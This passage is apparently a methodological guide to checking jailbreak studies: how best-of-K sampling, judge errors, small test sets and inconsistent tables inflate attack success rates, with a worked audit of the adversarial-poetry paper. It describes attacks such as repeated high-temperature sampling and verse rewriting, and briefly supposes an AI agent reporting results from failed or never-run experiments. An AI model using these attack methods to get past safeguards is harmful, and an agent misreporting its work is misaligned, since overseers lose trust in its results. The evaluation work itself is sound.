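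Because α differs between attacks, their ranking may change between one attempt and 100. On GPT-4.1 mini, the Augmentation attack started behind the ADV-LLM attack but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. In their analogy with medical trials, comparing three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one fails this condition, however many patients take part. The second condition is measurement validity, which errors by the judge and unsuitable goals can undermine.

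Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, which reported success rates of 89% for that attack and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked one for the judge. GCG revised its prompt over 500 steps but got only one response, to the final version. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, by trying 392 of the prompts it produced during its search.

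They also tested the original paper's claim that some generation settings make models more vulnerable. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 plain requests under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

This happens because temperature changes how successes are spread over the requests. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% whether each request gets one attempt or 49. If every request succeeds on 20% of attempts, the rate rises from 20% with one attempt to almost 100% with 49. Raising the temperature moved the model partway from the first pattern to the second.

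### Plain requests, 50 times each

Repeated sampling might make a plain request as effective as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with the 160 requests from the large jailbreak comparison they had reviewed. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a temperature of 2.0, and their judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The original comparison allowed about 50 attempts, and the best of its 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, while most of the others reached less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best jailbreak worked better than plain requests.

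The set-up is somewhat unclear because the main text lists the 7B version of the model and 50 samples, while the appendix describes running these requests on the 13B version with 49 samples per setting.

Solving the best-of-K formula for *p* converts the 83% into a rate per attempt:

$$p = 1-(1-0.83)^{1/50} \approx 0.035$$

This 3.5% is correct only if the attempts are independent, every request has the same chance of success and the judge makes no mistakes.

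The requests almost certainly differed in their chance of success. The original comparison reported that 31% of them succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat in a single attempt, and some are questions that no usage policy clearly forbids. If 31% of the requests always succeeded and each of the others had a 2.8% chance per attempt, the best-of-50 rate would again be 83%, but the average single-attempt rate would be 33%. A best-of-50 rate of 83% is therefore compatible with very different single-attempt rates.

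Judge errors are a more serious problem. If the judge wrongly accepted 3.5% of failed responses at random, the reported rate would be 83% even if no attack succeeded. A temperature of 2.0 makes a model's text much more random. The judge was the preference-trained classifier that Nguyen and colleagues also used. The paper on Generation Exploitation, which introduced this classifier, reported that the classifier had accepted responses consisting only of end-of-text or unknown-word markers, which the paper then filtered out.

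Chouldechova and colleagues set judge errors aside in this part of their argument. Their experiment is good evidence that repeated sampling can match the reported success rate of an elaborate jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that the model gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests.

### Changing the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna 7B and reversed their ranking. The success rates below come from their StrongREJECT-style judge:

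| | DeepInception | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 32% with one response per goal | 64% with up to 25 responses |
| Changed test | 66% with five responses | 16% with up to five responses |

The rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The number of responses doesn't explain the whole change, because the researchers also cut the attack from five separate searches to one. Each revision builds on the last, so a single search explores fewer kinds of prompt than five would.

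DeepInception isolates the effect of repeated attempts more cleanly because it only got more responses to the same prompt. If every goal had a 32% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have succeeded at least once on 85% of goals. The measured rate was lower, at 66%, as expected if some goals are harder than others.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. After one attempt per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. After 100 attempts, it was 100% under the keyword list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge.

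Some of the responses behind the 100% were incoherent text with a few words from the request. The 50% is more worrying. One of the researchers informally reviewed the responses, without written criteria, and estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. Under the same judge, none of the eight jailbreaks in the main test scored above 30% on Llama 2. Making each request 100 times without a jailbreak therefore scored higher than every jailbreak, although each jailbreak had far fewer attempts.

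Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They did not determine how many of the extra successes were real and how many were incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict every time it is run. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that rates based on a single verdict are inflated.

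The stricter rule can only lower the rate, so the drop doesn't establish this. If a judge accepts a response with probability *p* each time, it accepts it ten times in a row with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>, which is never higher than *p*. If the judge accepts a truly harmful response 95% of the time, that response would pass all ten checks only about 60% of the time, and the rule would wrongly reject it the other 40%. Requiring ten verdicts removes false positives but also rejects some real successes. Finding out which effect is larger would require human labels.

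The drop shows that the judges were inconsistent. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the rates were the same with one verdict as with ten. Setting the temperature to zero is therefore a simpler way to remove this inconsistency than collecting ten verdicts, although the judge can still repeat the same mistake.

The paper's introduction and results differ on the effect of judge temperature. According to the introduction, raising it from 0 to 1 increases the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points. The results section reports decreases of 15 to 54 points, the largest in the ten-verdict rate of an attack called Crescendo, which fell from 86% to 32%. The decrease is more plausible because it is reported with the rates themselves, and because a more random judge is less likely to give the same verdict ten times.

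The size of the test set is also unclear. The results section mentions ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. The appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five runs each, but the prompts are supposed to be a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful goals. The rates quoted above (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of 2%, which is what ten prompts with five runs each would produce. If so, the drop of 12 to 24 points represents 6 to 12 changed outcomes out of 50, from only ten different requests.

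Monteuuis and colleagues also tried requiring ten harmful verdicts during the search for a prompt, which raised the final ten-verdict rate by 12 to 30 points. However, a stricter search runs longer, up to 10,000 candidates for Best-of-N, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts.

Chance affects the search as well as the judge. Repeating an attack with a different random seed usually changed the rate by up to 20 points, and by 50 points for one version of Best-of-N. Setting the target's temperature to zero doesn't always remove this variation. When the team sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two hosted models at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5's responses matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 58.5%.

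### Giving every attack the same number of attempts

A more direct remedy is to give every attack the same limit on attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks with a limit of 100 responses from the target per goal. Refusals, blocked requests and warm-up attempts count towards the limit. The paper reports the success rate at every number of attempts up to 100, so readers can compare the attacks at whichever number is relevant.

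Which attack ranked higher depended on how many attempts were allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 goals from HarmBench, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of goals after five attempts, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 attempts, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. That final lead is only nine goals, so it could be due to chance, but TAP's early advantage had clearly gone.

Best-of-N, a simple attack that doesn't use a helper model, also did well, with an average success rate of 81.3% over five targets. Of the seven attacks that use a helper model, only ReNeLLM had a higher average, at 98.7%. But results varied by target. On GPT-4o, Best-of-N reached 54.5%, compared with 85.0% for TAP.

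Attacks given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computation. In a further test with a limit of 20 attempts, TAP called its helper model about 50 times per goal on average, and ReNeLLM about 19 times. He and colleagues therefore record helper calls separately from attempts. They acknowledge that their method ignores the price and length of each call and the time people spend writing templates, and that it doesn't yet cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

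It also doesn't correct for judge errors, which add up over the attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N averaged 27.4 attempts per goal and ReNeLLM averaged 2.5. If the judge's false-positive rate is the same for both, false positives will inflate Best-of-N's success rate more.

### Reporting results for every setting

Researchers also get extra chances when they try several versions of an attack and report the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a separate study from the MLCommons benchmark, propose reporting the whole range. They tested PAIR with three templates and one, two or three rounds of revision, which makes nine settings. They also tested an attack called bijection learning with 36 settings. Each test used the same 100 goals:

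| Attack and target | Best setting | Average over settings | Goals that succeeded under any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They summarise the gap between the best and average settings as a share of the best rate:

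$$\text{variant sensitivity} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{average ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

For PAIR on Mistral 7B, this is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. A value near 0 means most settings work about as well as the best one, and a value near 1 means most settings hardly work.

The result depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. If they include only the three-round versions of PAIR, the average rises to 59% and the sensitivity falls to 0.14. An attacker who knows that three rounds work better than one has no reason to run only one round, so including the one-round versions makes the attack look less reliable than it would be in practice. The average is useful only if the paper lists the settings it includes.

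The last column of the table is a best-of-K rate, because each goal gets a new chance under each setting. Maple and colleagues take the increase from 69% to 88% as a sign that different templates work on different goals. But if the three templates' successes were independent, the three-round versions would together cover about 93% of the goals. The measured 88% is a little lower, which suggests the templates tend to succeed on the same goals. Running the best template three times would show how much of the increase comes from the different wording and how much from the extra attempts. Counting a goal as a success if it succeeds under any setting also adds up the judge's false positives across settings.

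A competent attacker would use the best setting, which is a reason to report its success rate. Maple and colleagues agree that this rate is meaningful and want papers to keep reporting it, but they argue that an attacker can try more than one setting. On Mistral 7B, an attacker who stopped after PAIR's best setting would miss 19 of the 88 goals that the attack could reach, and so would a defender who tested only that setting.

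### When best-of-K is the right measure

Best-of-K is the right measure for a persistent attacker, who can send the same request many times and needs only one attempt to succeed. Feng and colleagues argue that the success rate over a large number of attempts describes this risk better than the rate for one attempt, because attackers can automate their attempts and run many in parallel. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts may look safe in a single-attempt test but would offer little protection against such an attacker.

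K should still be a number of attempts the attacker could realistically make. Someone with a downloaded model can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. Rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions make unlimited attempts unrealistic on a hosted service, as He and colleagues point out.

The attacker also has to recognise the good answer. Someone who wants working code can run each version until one works, but someone who gets 100 different chemical procedures, only one of them correct, may have no safe way to tell which it is. A best-of-100 rate would count that goal as a success because the judge identified the correct procedure, even though the attacker might not.

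The single-attempt rate is better for estimating how often a model will answer a harmful request from someone who asks only once. The fraction of attempts that succeed is more informative for a jailbreak that people share online and expect to work every time. A rule that requires several successes in a row may also be useful there.

Researchers who use best-of-K to show that a jailbreak works should also send the plain requests K times, as Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both recommend. Suppose a new attack on Llama 2 7B reached a 60% success rate in 100 attempts under Nguyen and colleagues' StrongREJECT-style judge. This would look like a major vulnerability compared with the 0% for plain requests sent once, but plain requests sent 100 times had already reached 50%.

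## What can a reader check with only the paper in hand?

A reader who has only the paper can check whether the paper compares its attack with plain requests, whether the reported percentages are possible, and whether the text agrees with the tables. The reader can also work out how precise a rate based on a small test can be.

### Possible percentages

If a team tries each of *n* goals once, the number of successes is a whole number, so the attack success rate must be a multiple of 100/*n*. With 50 goals, the rate must be a multiple of 2%, so it can be 62% but not 63%. The main results table of Nguyen and colleagues has 81 rates, each based on 50 goals, and all 81 are multiples of 2%.

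A percentage that the stated number of attempts can't produce usually means the real number was slightly different. Evertz and colleagues report 1,000 attempts on each model snapshot in their secret-key test, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.1%, but the rate for one GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot is 4.63%. The attempts were also supposed to be split evenly among 16 kinds of attack, which is impossible with 1,000. The real number was probably a little lower. For example, 46 successes in 993 attempts would give 4.63%, and 160 in 993 would give the 16.11% reported for the other GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot. A few missing attempts would not meaningfully change the large gap between these two rates.

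Missing attempts matter more when there are many of them or when they have something in common, for example if a provider's filter blocked them all.

The check works only if the steps between possible rates are larger than the rounding. With 1,000 goals and rates rounded to whole percentages, every value from 0% to 100% is possible, so no reported rate can be ruled out. Averages across models are harder to check because three models with 50 goals each make 150 cases, which shrinks the steps from two percentage points to two thirds of a point.

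### Agreement between the text and the tables

Errors often arise when researchers rerun an experiment and update the tables but not the text. A reader can look for these errors by counting the rows that a sentence describes, recalculating the totals and comparing the abstract with the results.

A reader can check whether a paper's percentages match its counts. For example, Evertz and colleagues report that 15.3% of 72 papers, or eight, clearly used language models to label data without checking the labels. But eight of 72 is 11.1%, and 15.3% would be 11 papers.

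The count of eight is almost certainly right and the percentage a misprint, because the count fits the study's other figures. Another six papers had the problem in part and one probably had it, so a count of eight makes 15 affected papers in total. According to the study, nine of the affected papers, or 60%, discussed the problem. Nine is 60% of 15, but only 50% of 18, which would be the total if the percentage were right.

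### Confidence intervals

A rate from a small test could easily have been different with other goals of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small tests:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

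Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of goals and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two successes on 20 goals, *p̂* is 0.1 and the Wilson interval is 0.164 ± 0.137, or roughly 3% to 30%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative rates. It does even worse with no successes on 20 goals, where it gives exactly 0% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for that result is 0% to 16%.

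A 62% success rate on 50 goals has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 74%. If another attack scored 56% on a different set of 50 goals, the difference would be weak evidence that the first attack is better.

The interval covers only chance variation in which goals were tested and how the model responded. It doesn't cover a judge's mistakes, and it assumes that the goals are a fair sample and that their outcomes are independent. A paper's interval may also measure a different kind of variation. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), which tests attacks that learn by trial and error, calculates its intervals across five runs with different random seeds. Those intervals show how much the rate varies between runs, which may be quite different from how much it would vary with new goals.

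### A baseline without the attack

That paper includes a comparison that its predecessor lacked. The researchers sent the unmodified harmful requests through the same system and recorded a success rate of 13.75% on Llama 3.2 1B, with an interval of 1.8% to 25.63%. One version of the attack reached 32.4%, so it added about 19 percentage points.

Baselines can also differ a lot between models in the same paper. Using a StrongREJECT-style judge, Nguyen and colleagues found that plain requests succeeded on 24% of goals on Vicuna and on none on Llama 2 or Qwen3. PAIR succeeded on 34% of goals on Vicuna, only ten points above the baseline, and on 20% on Qwen3, twenty points above it. The translation attack succeeded on 6% on Vicuna, well below the baseline, so translating the requests made them less likely to succeed.

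With 50 goals, even PAIR's ten-point advantage over plain requests on Vicuna could be due to chance. The Wilson intervals are 14% to 37% for plain requests and 22% to 48% for PAIR. Overlapping intervals don't prove the two rates are the same. A better test would compare the outcomes goal by goal, but the table doesn't include those results.

### Worked example: the poetry jailbreak

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) reports that language models often answer harmful requests written as verse. The team wrote 20 poems by hand, sent each one once to 25 models and got a success rate of 62%. They also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful MLCommons prompts into verse, which raised the average success rate from 8.08% to 43.07%. They withheld the 20 handwritten poems for safety reasons, so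 readers can't judge them directly.

An audit should start with the latest version, because authors often correct misprints after posting a preprint. The figures here come from version 2. A copy saved in January 2026 has the same tables and mismatches, but the authors may have fixed them in a later version.

The success rates in the two main tables are arithmetically possible and give the same total. One table gives a rate for each model. Each model received 20 poems, so the rates should be multiples of 5%, and all 25 are. The other table gives a rate for each poem. Each poem went to 25 models, so those rates should be multiples of 4%, and all 20 are. Converting the rates in either table back to counts gives 310 successes in 500 trials, which is exactly 62%.

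A reader can also apply a stricter test. The tables are supposed to be the row and column totals of a single grid, with 25 models down the side and 20 poems along the top. Some sets of totals can't come from such a grid, even if both add up to 310. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems, so every poem must have succeeded on at least one model. The Gale–Ryser theorem in combinatorics gives the full condition, and these totals meet it.

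The text is much less reliable than the tables:

| Claim in the text | What the tables give |
|---|---|
| 13 models exceeded 70% on the 20 poems | 12 models, or 15 including those at exactly 70% |
| Five models stayed below 35% | Four, or six including those at exactly 35% |
| Claude models had rates of 45–55% | 45%, 35% and 10% |
| Gemini models reached 90–100% | 100%, 90% and 75% |
| DeepSeek models exceeded 95% | 95%, 95% and 85% |
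| Eight poems about weapons of mass destruction and three about loss of control over AI | Seven and four |
| A poem about stealing a model's weights reached 60% | 76%, which the text also gives elsewhere |
| Verse raised success rates by up to three times (introduction) | Up to 18.9 times, close to the 18 in the abstract |
| MLCommons' own jailbreaks raised its rate from about 10% to 20% | From 20.11% to 39.93% |

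Most of these errors make the attack look stronger. The mistake about Claude is probably the most misleading, since the three Claude models average 30% in the table and the text puts them at around 50%. It may come from misreading the row for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 55% safe responses and 45% unsafe ones. A later paper from the same lab puts Anthropic's average on the poems below 35%, which agrees with the table.

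The last row of the table shows that MLCommons' jailbreaks added almost 20 points, compared with 35 from verse. The gap would be wider if the jailbreaks had added only about 10. Neither comparison is exact, because MLCommons used a different judge, as Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes for the human check on the judges. The introduction describes people rating 5% of all outputs. Sending 2,400 prompts to each of 25 models produces about 60,000 outputs, so 5% would be 3,000. The methods section reports 2,100 labels on 600 outputs, which is 1%. The team may have planned a larger sample or counted differently. Either way, 600 is the better figure to rely on because it is more detailed.

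### Which of the paper's conclusions survive

Twenty poems are enough to distinguish models with very different attack success rates. The attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with all 20 poems (95% Wilson interval 84% to 100%) and against GPT-5 with two (3% to 30%), so the models clearly differed on requests like these.

Twenty poems are too few for finer comparisons between models. Bisconti and colleagues observe that smaller models refuse more often than larger ones from the same provider, and illustrate this with attack success rates of 0% for GPT-5 nano, 5% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for GPT-5. Those rates represent zero, one and two successful poems. The larger test supports the claim better, with rates of 1.47%, 3.73% and 6.14% for the same three models on about 1,200 poems each.

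The overall 62% comes from 500 trials, but these reused the same 20 poems. The Wilson interval for 310 successes in 500 trials, 58% to 66%, is therefore too narrow. Success rates for individual poems ranged from 24% to 84%, and treating each poem's rate as one observation gives an interval of about 54% to 70%. Neither interval accounts for how the team chose the poems. The main table's caption calls them the "Top 20", which might mean that they were the most successful of a larger set or might just be loose wording. If the team did select them by success rate, new poems by the same writers would probably do worse.

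The 62% has no baseline, which is the bigger problem. The paper describes pairs of poems and prose requests with the same meaning but gives no results for prose versions of the 20 poems.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a follow-up from the same lab, give some idea of how much a missing prose baseline could matter. They tested 20 poems and their prose versions, covering the same four kinds of risk, on Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25 models. Seven of the poems (35%) and six of the prose versions (30%) got an unsafe response. A reader given only the poem result would not have known that the baseline was nearly as high. The follow-up does not specify whether its 20 poems are the original ones, and a small test on one model can't show what the baseline would have been for the original 25.

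The 43.07% is better supported because the same 1,200 prompts succeeded 8.08% of the time in prose. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence, and the follow-up found a similar difference on Qwen3-14B, where 563 of 1,200 poems (46.92%) and 125 of 1,197 prose prompts (10.44%) succeeded. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verse, because length changed too. Sorokoletova and colleagues note that the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose.

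The larger test fails the check on possible percentages. With 1,200 prompts, nine successes would be 0.75% and ten would be 0.83%, but the table lists a baseline of 0.82% for two models. Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.60% on the poems is impossible for the same reason. Bisconti and colleagues discarded fewer than 1% of the poems for straying from their subject, which is too few to explain these percentages. Some responses were probably missing or could not be scored. If every model were missing 100 of its 1,200 responses to poems, and all the missing responses were refusals, the average success rate would fall from 43% to about 39%, still far above the baseline.

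The abstract's claim that success rates rose by up to 18 times is correct but easy to misread, because that figure comes from one model, Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. The next largest increase was 10.9 times, and the average rate rose by a factor of 5.3. A ratio becomes very large when the baseline is close to zero, so the increase in percentage points is usually more informative.

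The word "universal" in the title is an exaggeration. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe responses less often to verse (0.60%) than to prose (2.27%), and GPT-5 nano refused all 20 handwritten poems.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that their success rates are probably a lower bound and describe their evaluation as conservative. But in the same passage they note that language-model judges tend to label too many responses as harmful, which would push the rates up. They also count going along with a harmful request as unsafe, so the 62% isn't the share of responses with usable instructions.

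### Repetition and reproduction

Repetition can make a figure seem better established than it is. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discusses the poetry attack and cites the original results. Taranda's Latvian magazine column, *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?* (October 2026), repeated the 62%, the 43% and the 18-fold increase. Taranda warned that the study was still a preprint and that the models might have changed, but described the 18-fold increase as applying to several models when it applied to one. Neither article adds a measurement that would support the original rates.

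New experiments are better evidence, especially when an independent team runs them. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote MLCommons prompts in several literary styles and tested 31 models. The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones between 36.8% and 65.0%, depending on the style. This makes it less likely that Bisconti and colleagues' result was a fluke. But the two teams share a lab and some members, so this is not an independent reproduction.

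Follow-up papers also need checking. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tested 40 short stories on 26 models and reported an overall success rate of 71.3%. But the table containing that figure is captioned as covering the "top ten performing prompts". If the caption is right, the rate for all 40 stories would be lower.

The rates for individual models don't show how many responses were scored for each one. The highest rate is 94%, which isn't possible with 40 responses, since 37 successes would give 92.5% and 38 would give 95%. With ten stories, every rate would be a multiple of 10%. Dropped responses could explain the figure, since 34 of 36 rounds to 94%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate is also inconsistent, at 35% in the introduction and 33% in the results. Publishing the number of successes and scored responses for each model would resolve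 these discrepancies.

### Could someone have invented the results?

None of these checks would catch a careful forger, who could choose multiples of 5% when inventing rates for 20 prompts and use a spreadsheet to make the totals agree. An inconsistency also doesn't prove fraud, because many honest papers contain misprints.

There is now good evidence of invented material in accepted papers, but it concerns references. Language models can produce citations to papers that don't exist, and some authors don't check them:

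- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. The detection company GPTZero found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and having people verify what its software flagged. Between three and five reviewers had read each paper.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all papers from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and about half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.
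- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At one conference, the number rose from three to 17 in a year.

An invented reference can look convincing. In one example from *Testing Our Foundations*, the title and conference were real, but the listed authors were all well-known researchers in the field who had not written the paper. Searching for the title alone would have found a genuine paper, so a reader also needs to compare the authors, year and venue.

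Automated detectors can flag real references as fabricated and miss fabricated ones. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented after checking them by hand. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is a second audit of 50 survey papers on AI. The first version failed to extract any citations from 16 of them. The new audit found 13 fabricated references in four papers, including nine in papers the first version couldn't read. A detector may therefore report no fabricated references only because it couldn't process the file.

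Those 13 references were also concentrated in four of the 50 papers. One paper had seven of them among its 336 references, and another had four. Finding one invented reference is a good reason to check the rest of that paper's list.

A paper with faulty references may still report real experiments, because a team may run an experiment properly and then let a chatbot format the bibliography. The audits examined only references, so they provide no confirmed case of a jailbreak paper with invented success rates. Some of the affected papers may well be about jailbreaks, given how many such papers these conferences publish, but that would only show carelessness with citations.

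An AI agent that runs experiments and writes them up could report results from a run that failed or never took place, and the resulting table might still be consistent. A team that uses such agents should compare the reported number of attempts with its own saved requests and, if the target is a hosted model, with the provider's usage records.

### Signs of error and evidence of fabrication

Every failed check in the poetry paper has a plausible innocent explanation, such as a misread row, text left over from an earlier draft or responses that could not be scored. The failures are good reasons to use the tables instead of the text and to ask the authors for corrections, but they are not evidence that anyone made up data.

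A result that could not have happened is more serious. For example, a paper might report testing gpt-4-0314 two months after the model was shut down in March 2026. That discrepancy needs an explanation, though the date or model name could be a typo, or the team could have had special access.

The most useful first step is to ask the authors for the counts behind the rate, including how many responses they scored and excluded. If the answer doesn't resolve the problem, the reader can ask for dated transcripts. Records that contradict the paper, or the same responses presented as coming from different models, would be much stronger evidence of fabrication than an impossible percentage. Missing records are harder to interpret, since Nguyen and colleagues also lack complete attempt histories and nothing about their results suggests fabrication.

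### Asking a chatbot about a missing appendix

Asking a chatbot what a paper's appendix contains is risky when the appendix is missing, because the chatbot may invent a plausible one. Bisconti and colleagues, for example, state that they kept the sampling settings fixed across models but do not give the values. A chatbot asked for them might reply that the temperature was 0.7, a common setting that would not look suspicious.

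A chatbot could invent the withheld poems even more easily. The paper prints a harmless poem about baking a cake to show the general form, and a chatbot could present it as one of the 20 or write new ones in the same style. Getting a different success rate with those poems would not show whether the original 62% was correct.

It is safer to give the chatbot the complete file, ask for the exact sentence that states the setting and its page number, and then find that sentence in the paper. If it isn't there, the reader should treat the setting as unreported. If the chatbot replies that the paper doesn't mention a setting, the reader should check that too, because the chatbot may have read only part of a long file or missed text inside an image.

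## How can a reader test the claim by running something?

If the paper's transcripts are available, the best first test is to label the saved responses, which takes little effort and sends nothing to the target model. The next best is to rerun the paper's code. Rebuilding the attack from the paper's text is the slowest test and the hardest to interpret, so it makes sense only when there is no code.

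### With transcripts: label the responses again

Suppose a paper has 1,000 saved responses and its judge counted 600 of them as successes. The reader draws 100 at random from those 600 and another 100 from the 400 the judge rejected. The first sample is enough to estimate how many of the recorded successes are false. Estimating the false-positive rate takes both samples, because it is the share of all actual failures that the judge counted as successes.

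Two people then label the 200 responses in shuffled order, without seeing the judge's verdicts, the name of the attack or each other's labels. Gao's audit of 80 responses is a good model. Both raters first had to pass a calibration round, in which one recognised all 12 clearly harmful responses and the other recognised 11, and they could answer "unsure". Gao reported raw agreement instead of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because kappa is uninformative when nearly every response deserves the same label.

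The raters also need a written definition of success. To check the published figure, they should use the paper's own definition, even if they would prefer a stricter one. If the paper doesn't give one, they can use the scheme from the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues score each response from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on how much it helps someone carry it out. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores low on the first scale and high on the second.

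Say the raters confirm 80 of the 100 accepted responses and find five real successes among the 100 rejected ones. Scaled up to the full set, that gives:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Failures | 120 | 380 | 500 |

The paper's 60% becomes about 50%, and the judge's false-positive rate is 120/500, or 24%. These are rough estimates. The Wilson interval for 80 out of 100 is 71% to 87%, so the number of false successes could be from about 80 to 175. If the paper counts goals and allows several attempts at each, the reader should sample whole goals and label every response to them.

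A reader can also rerun the paper's judge to check whether it returns the saved verdicts. Gao did this with a compressed copy of the HarmBench classifier on a single free graphics processor, and it matched the saved verdicts on 98.7% of responses. Any other judge should be given exactly the same responses. A reader could easily get this wrong with Nguyen and colleagues' study, where the keyword list checked every response to a goal but the trained classifier checked only one, picked by a separate scoring model. A file with only the picked responses would not be enough to repeat that comparison.

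### With code: rerun one published number

Before running anything, the reader should choose one cell of the results table, meaning one attack on one target under one judge. A cell with a downloadable target is best, because that model will still be available. The paper's highest rate is a poor choice, because the highest of many results is usually partly due to luck and will tend to be lower in a rerun.

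Pinning versions means fixing the exact revision of the attack code, the software libraries, the model file and its precision, the judge, and anything else that could change between runs. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox requires users to choose the precision explicitly, and it records the effort spent finding a prompt separately from the effort spent sampling responses. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, includes 13 published judges and warns users when their settings differ from the original ones.

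The first run should use the paper's settings, including any that look like mistakes. A run on three or four goals is enough to catch crashes. After a full run, the reader can repeat it with other random seeds to see how much the attack success rate varies with the seed alone, before changing a setting. Changing two settings at once makes the result hard to explain, as happened with Nguyen and colleagues' rewriting attack.

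### With only the text: list every guess

Someone rebuilding an attack from its description will have to guess at missing details, and should write down each guess when making it. Fang and colleagues had to make substitutions in their system, Jailbreak Foundry, even with the original code. Their version of an attack called ABJ uses GPT-4o mini as the helper model because the original helper's provider was unavailable, and their version of ReNeLLM fixes the temperature at 0.5, whereas the original picks a new value for each call.

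The reader can also turn the list of guesses into questions to email to the authors. A specific question, such as how many retries the program allowed, is more likely to get an answer than a general request for details. It is also worth asking for the outcome on each goal, which would make the later comparison much stronger.

If nobody replies, the reader can run the attack with plausible values for the missing settings and report the range of success rates. Suppose the paper omits the helper model, the temperature and the number of retries. Two plausible values for each make eight versions of the attack. If their success rates range from 55% to 93%, a published 90% is believable but depends on the omitted details. If they range from 30% to 65%, either the reader hasn't tried the right combination or something else is wrong.

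All eight rates belong in the write-up, as Maple and colleagues recommend in their study of attack settings, and reporting them takes almost no extra work once the responses exist. Reporting only the version that comes closest to the published rate would be misleading, because with enough versions one may match by luck. The MLCommons team avoided part of this problem by comparing settings on about 15 development prompts that it kept out of the benchmark. It then used the settings with the highest success rates. That suits a benchmark designed to use strong attacks, but it would bias a test of someone else's figure.

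### Controls

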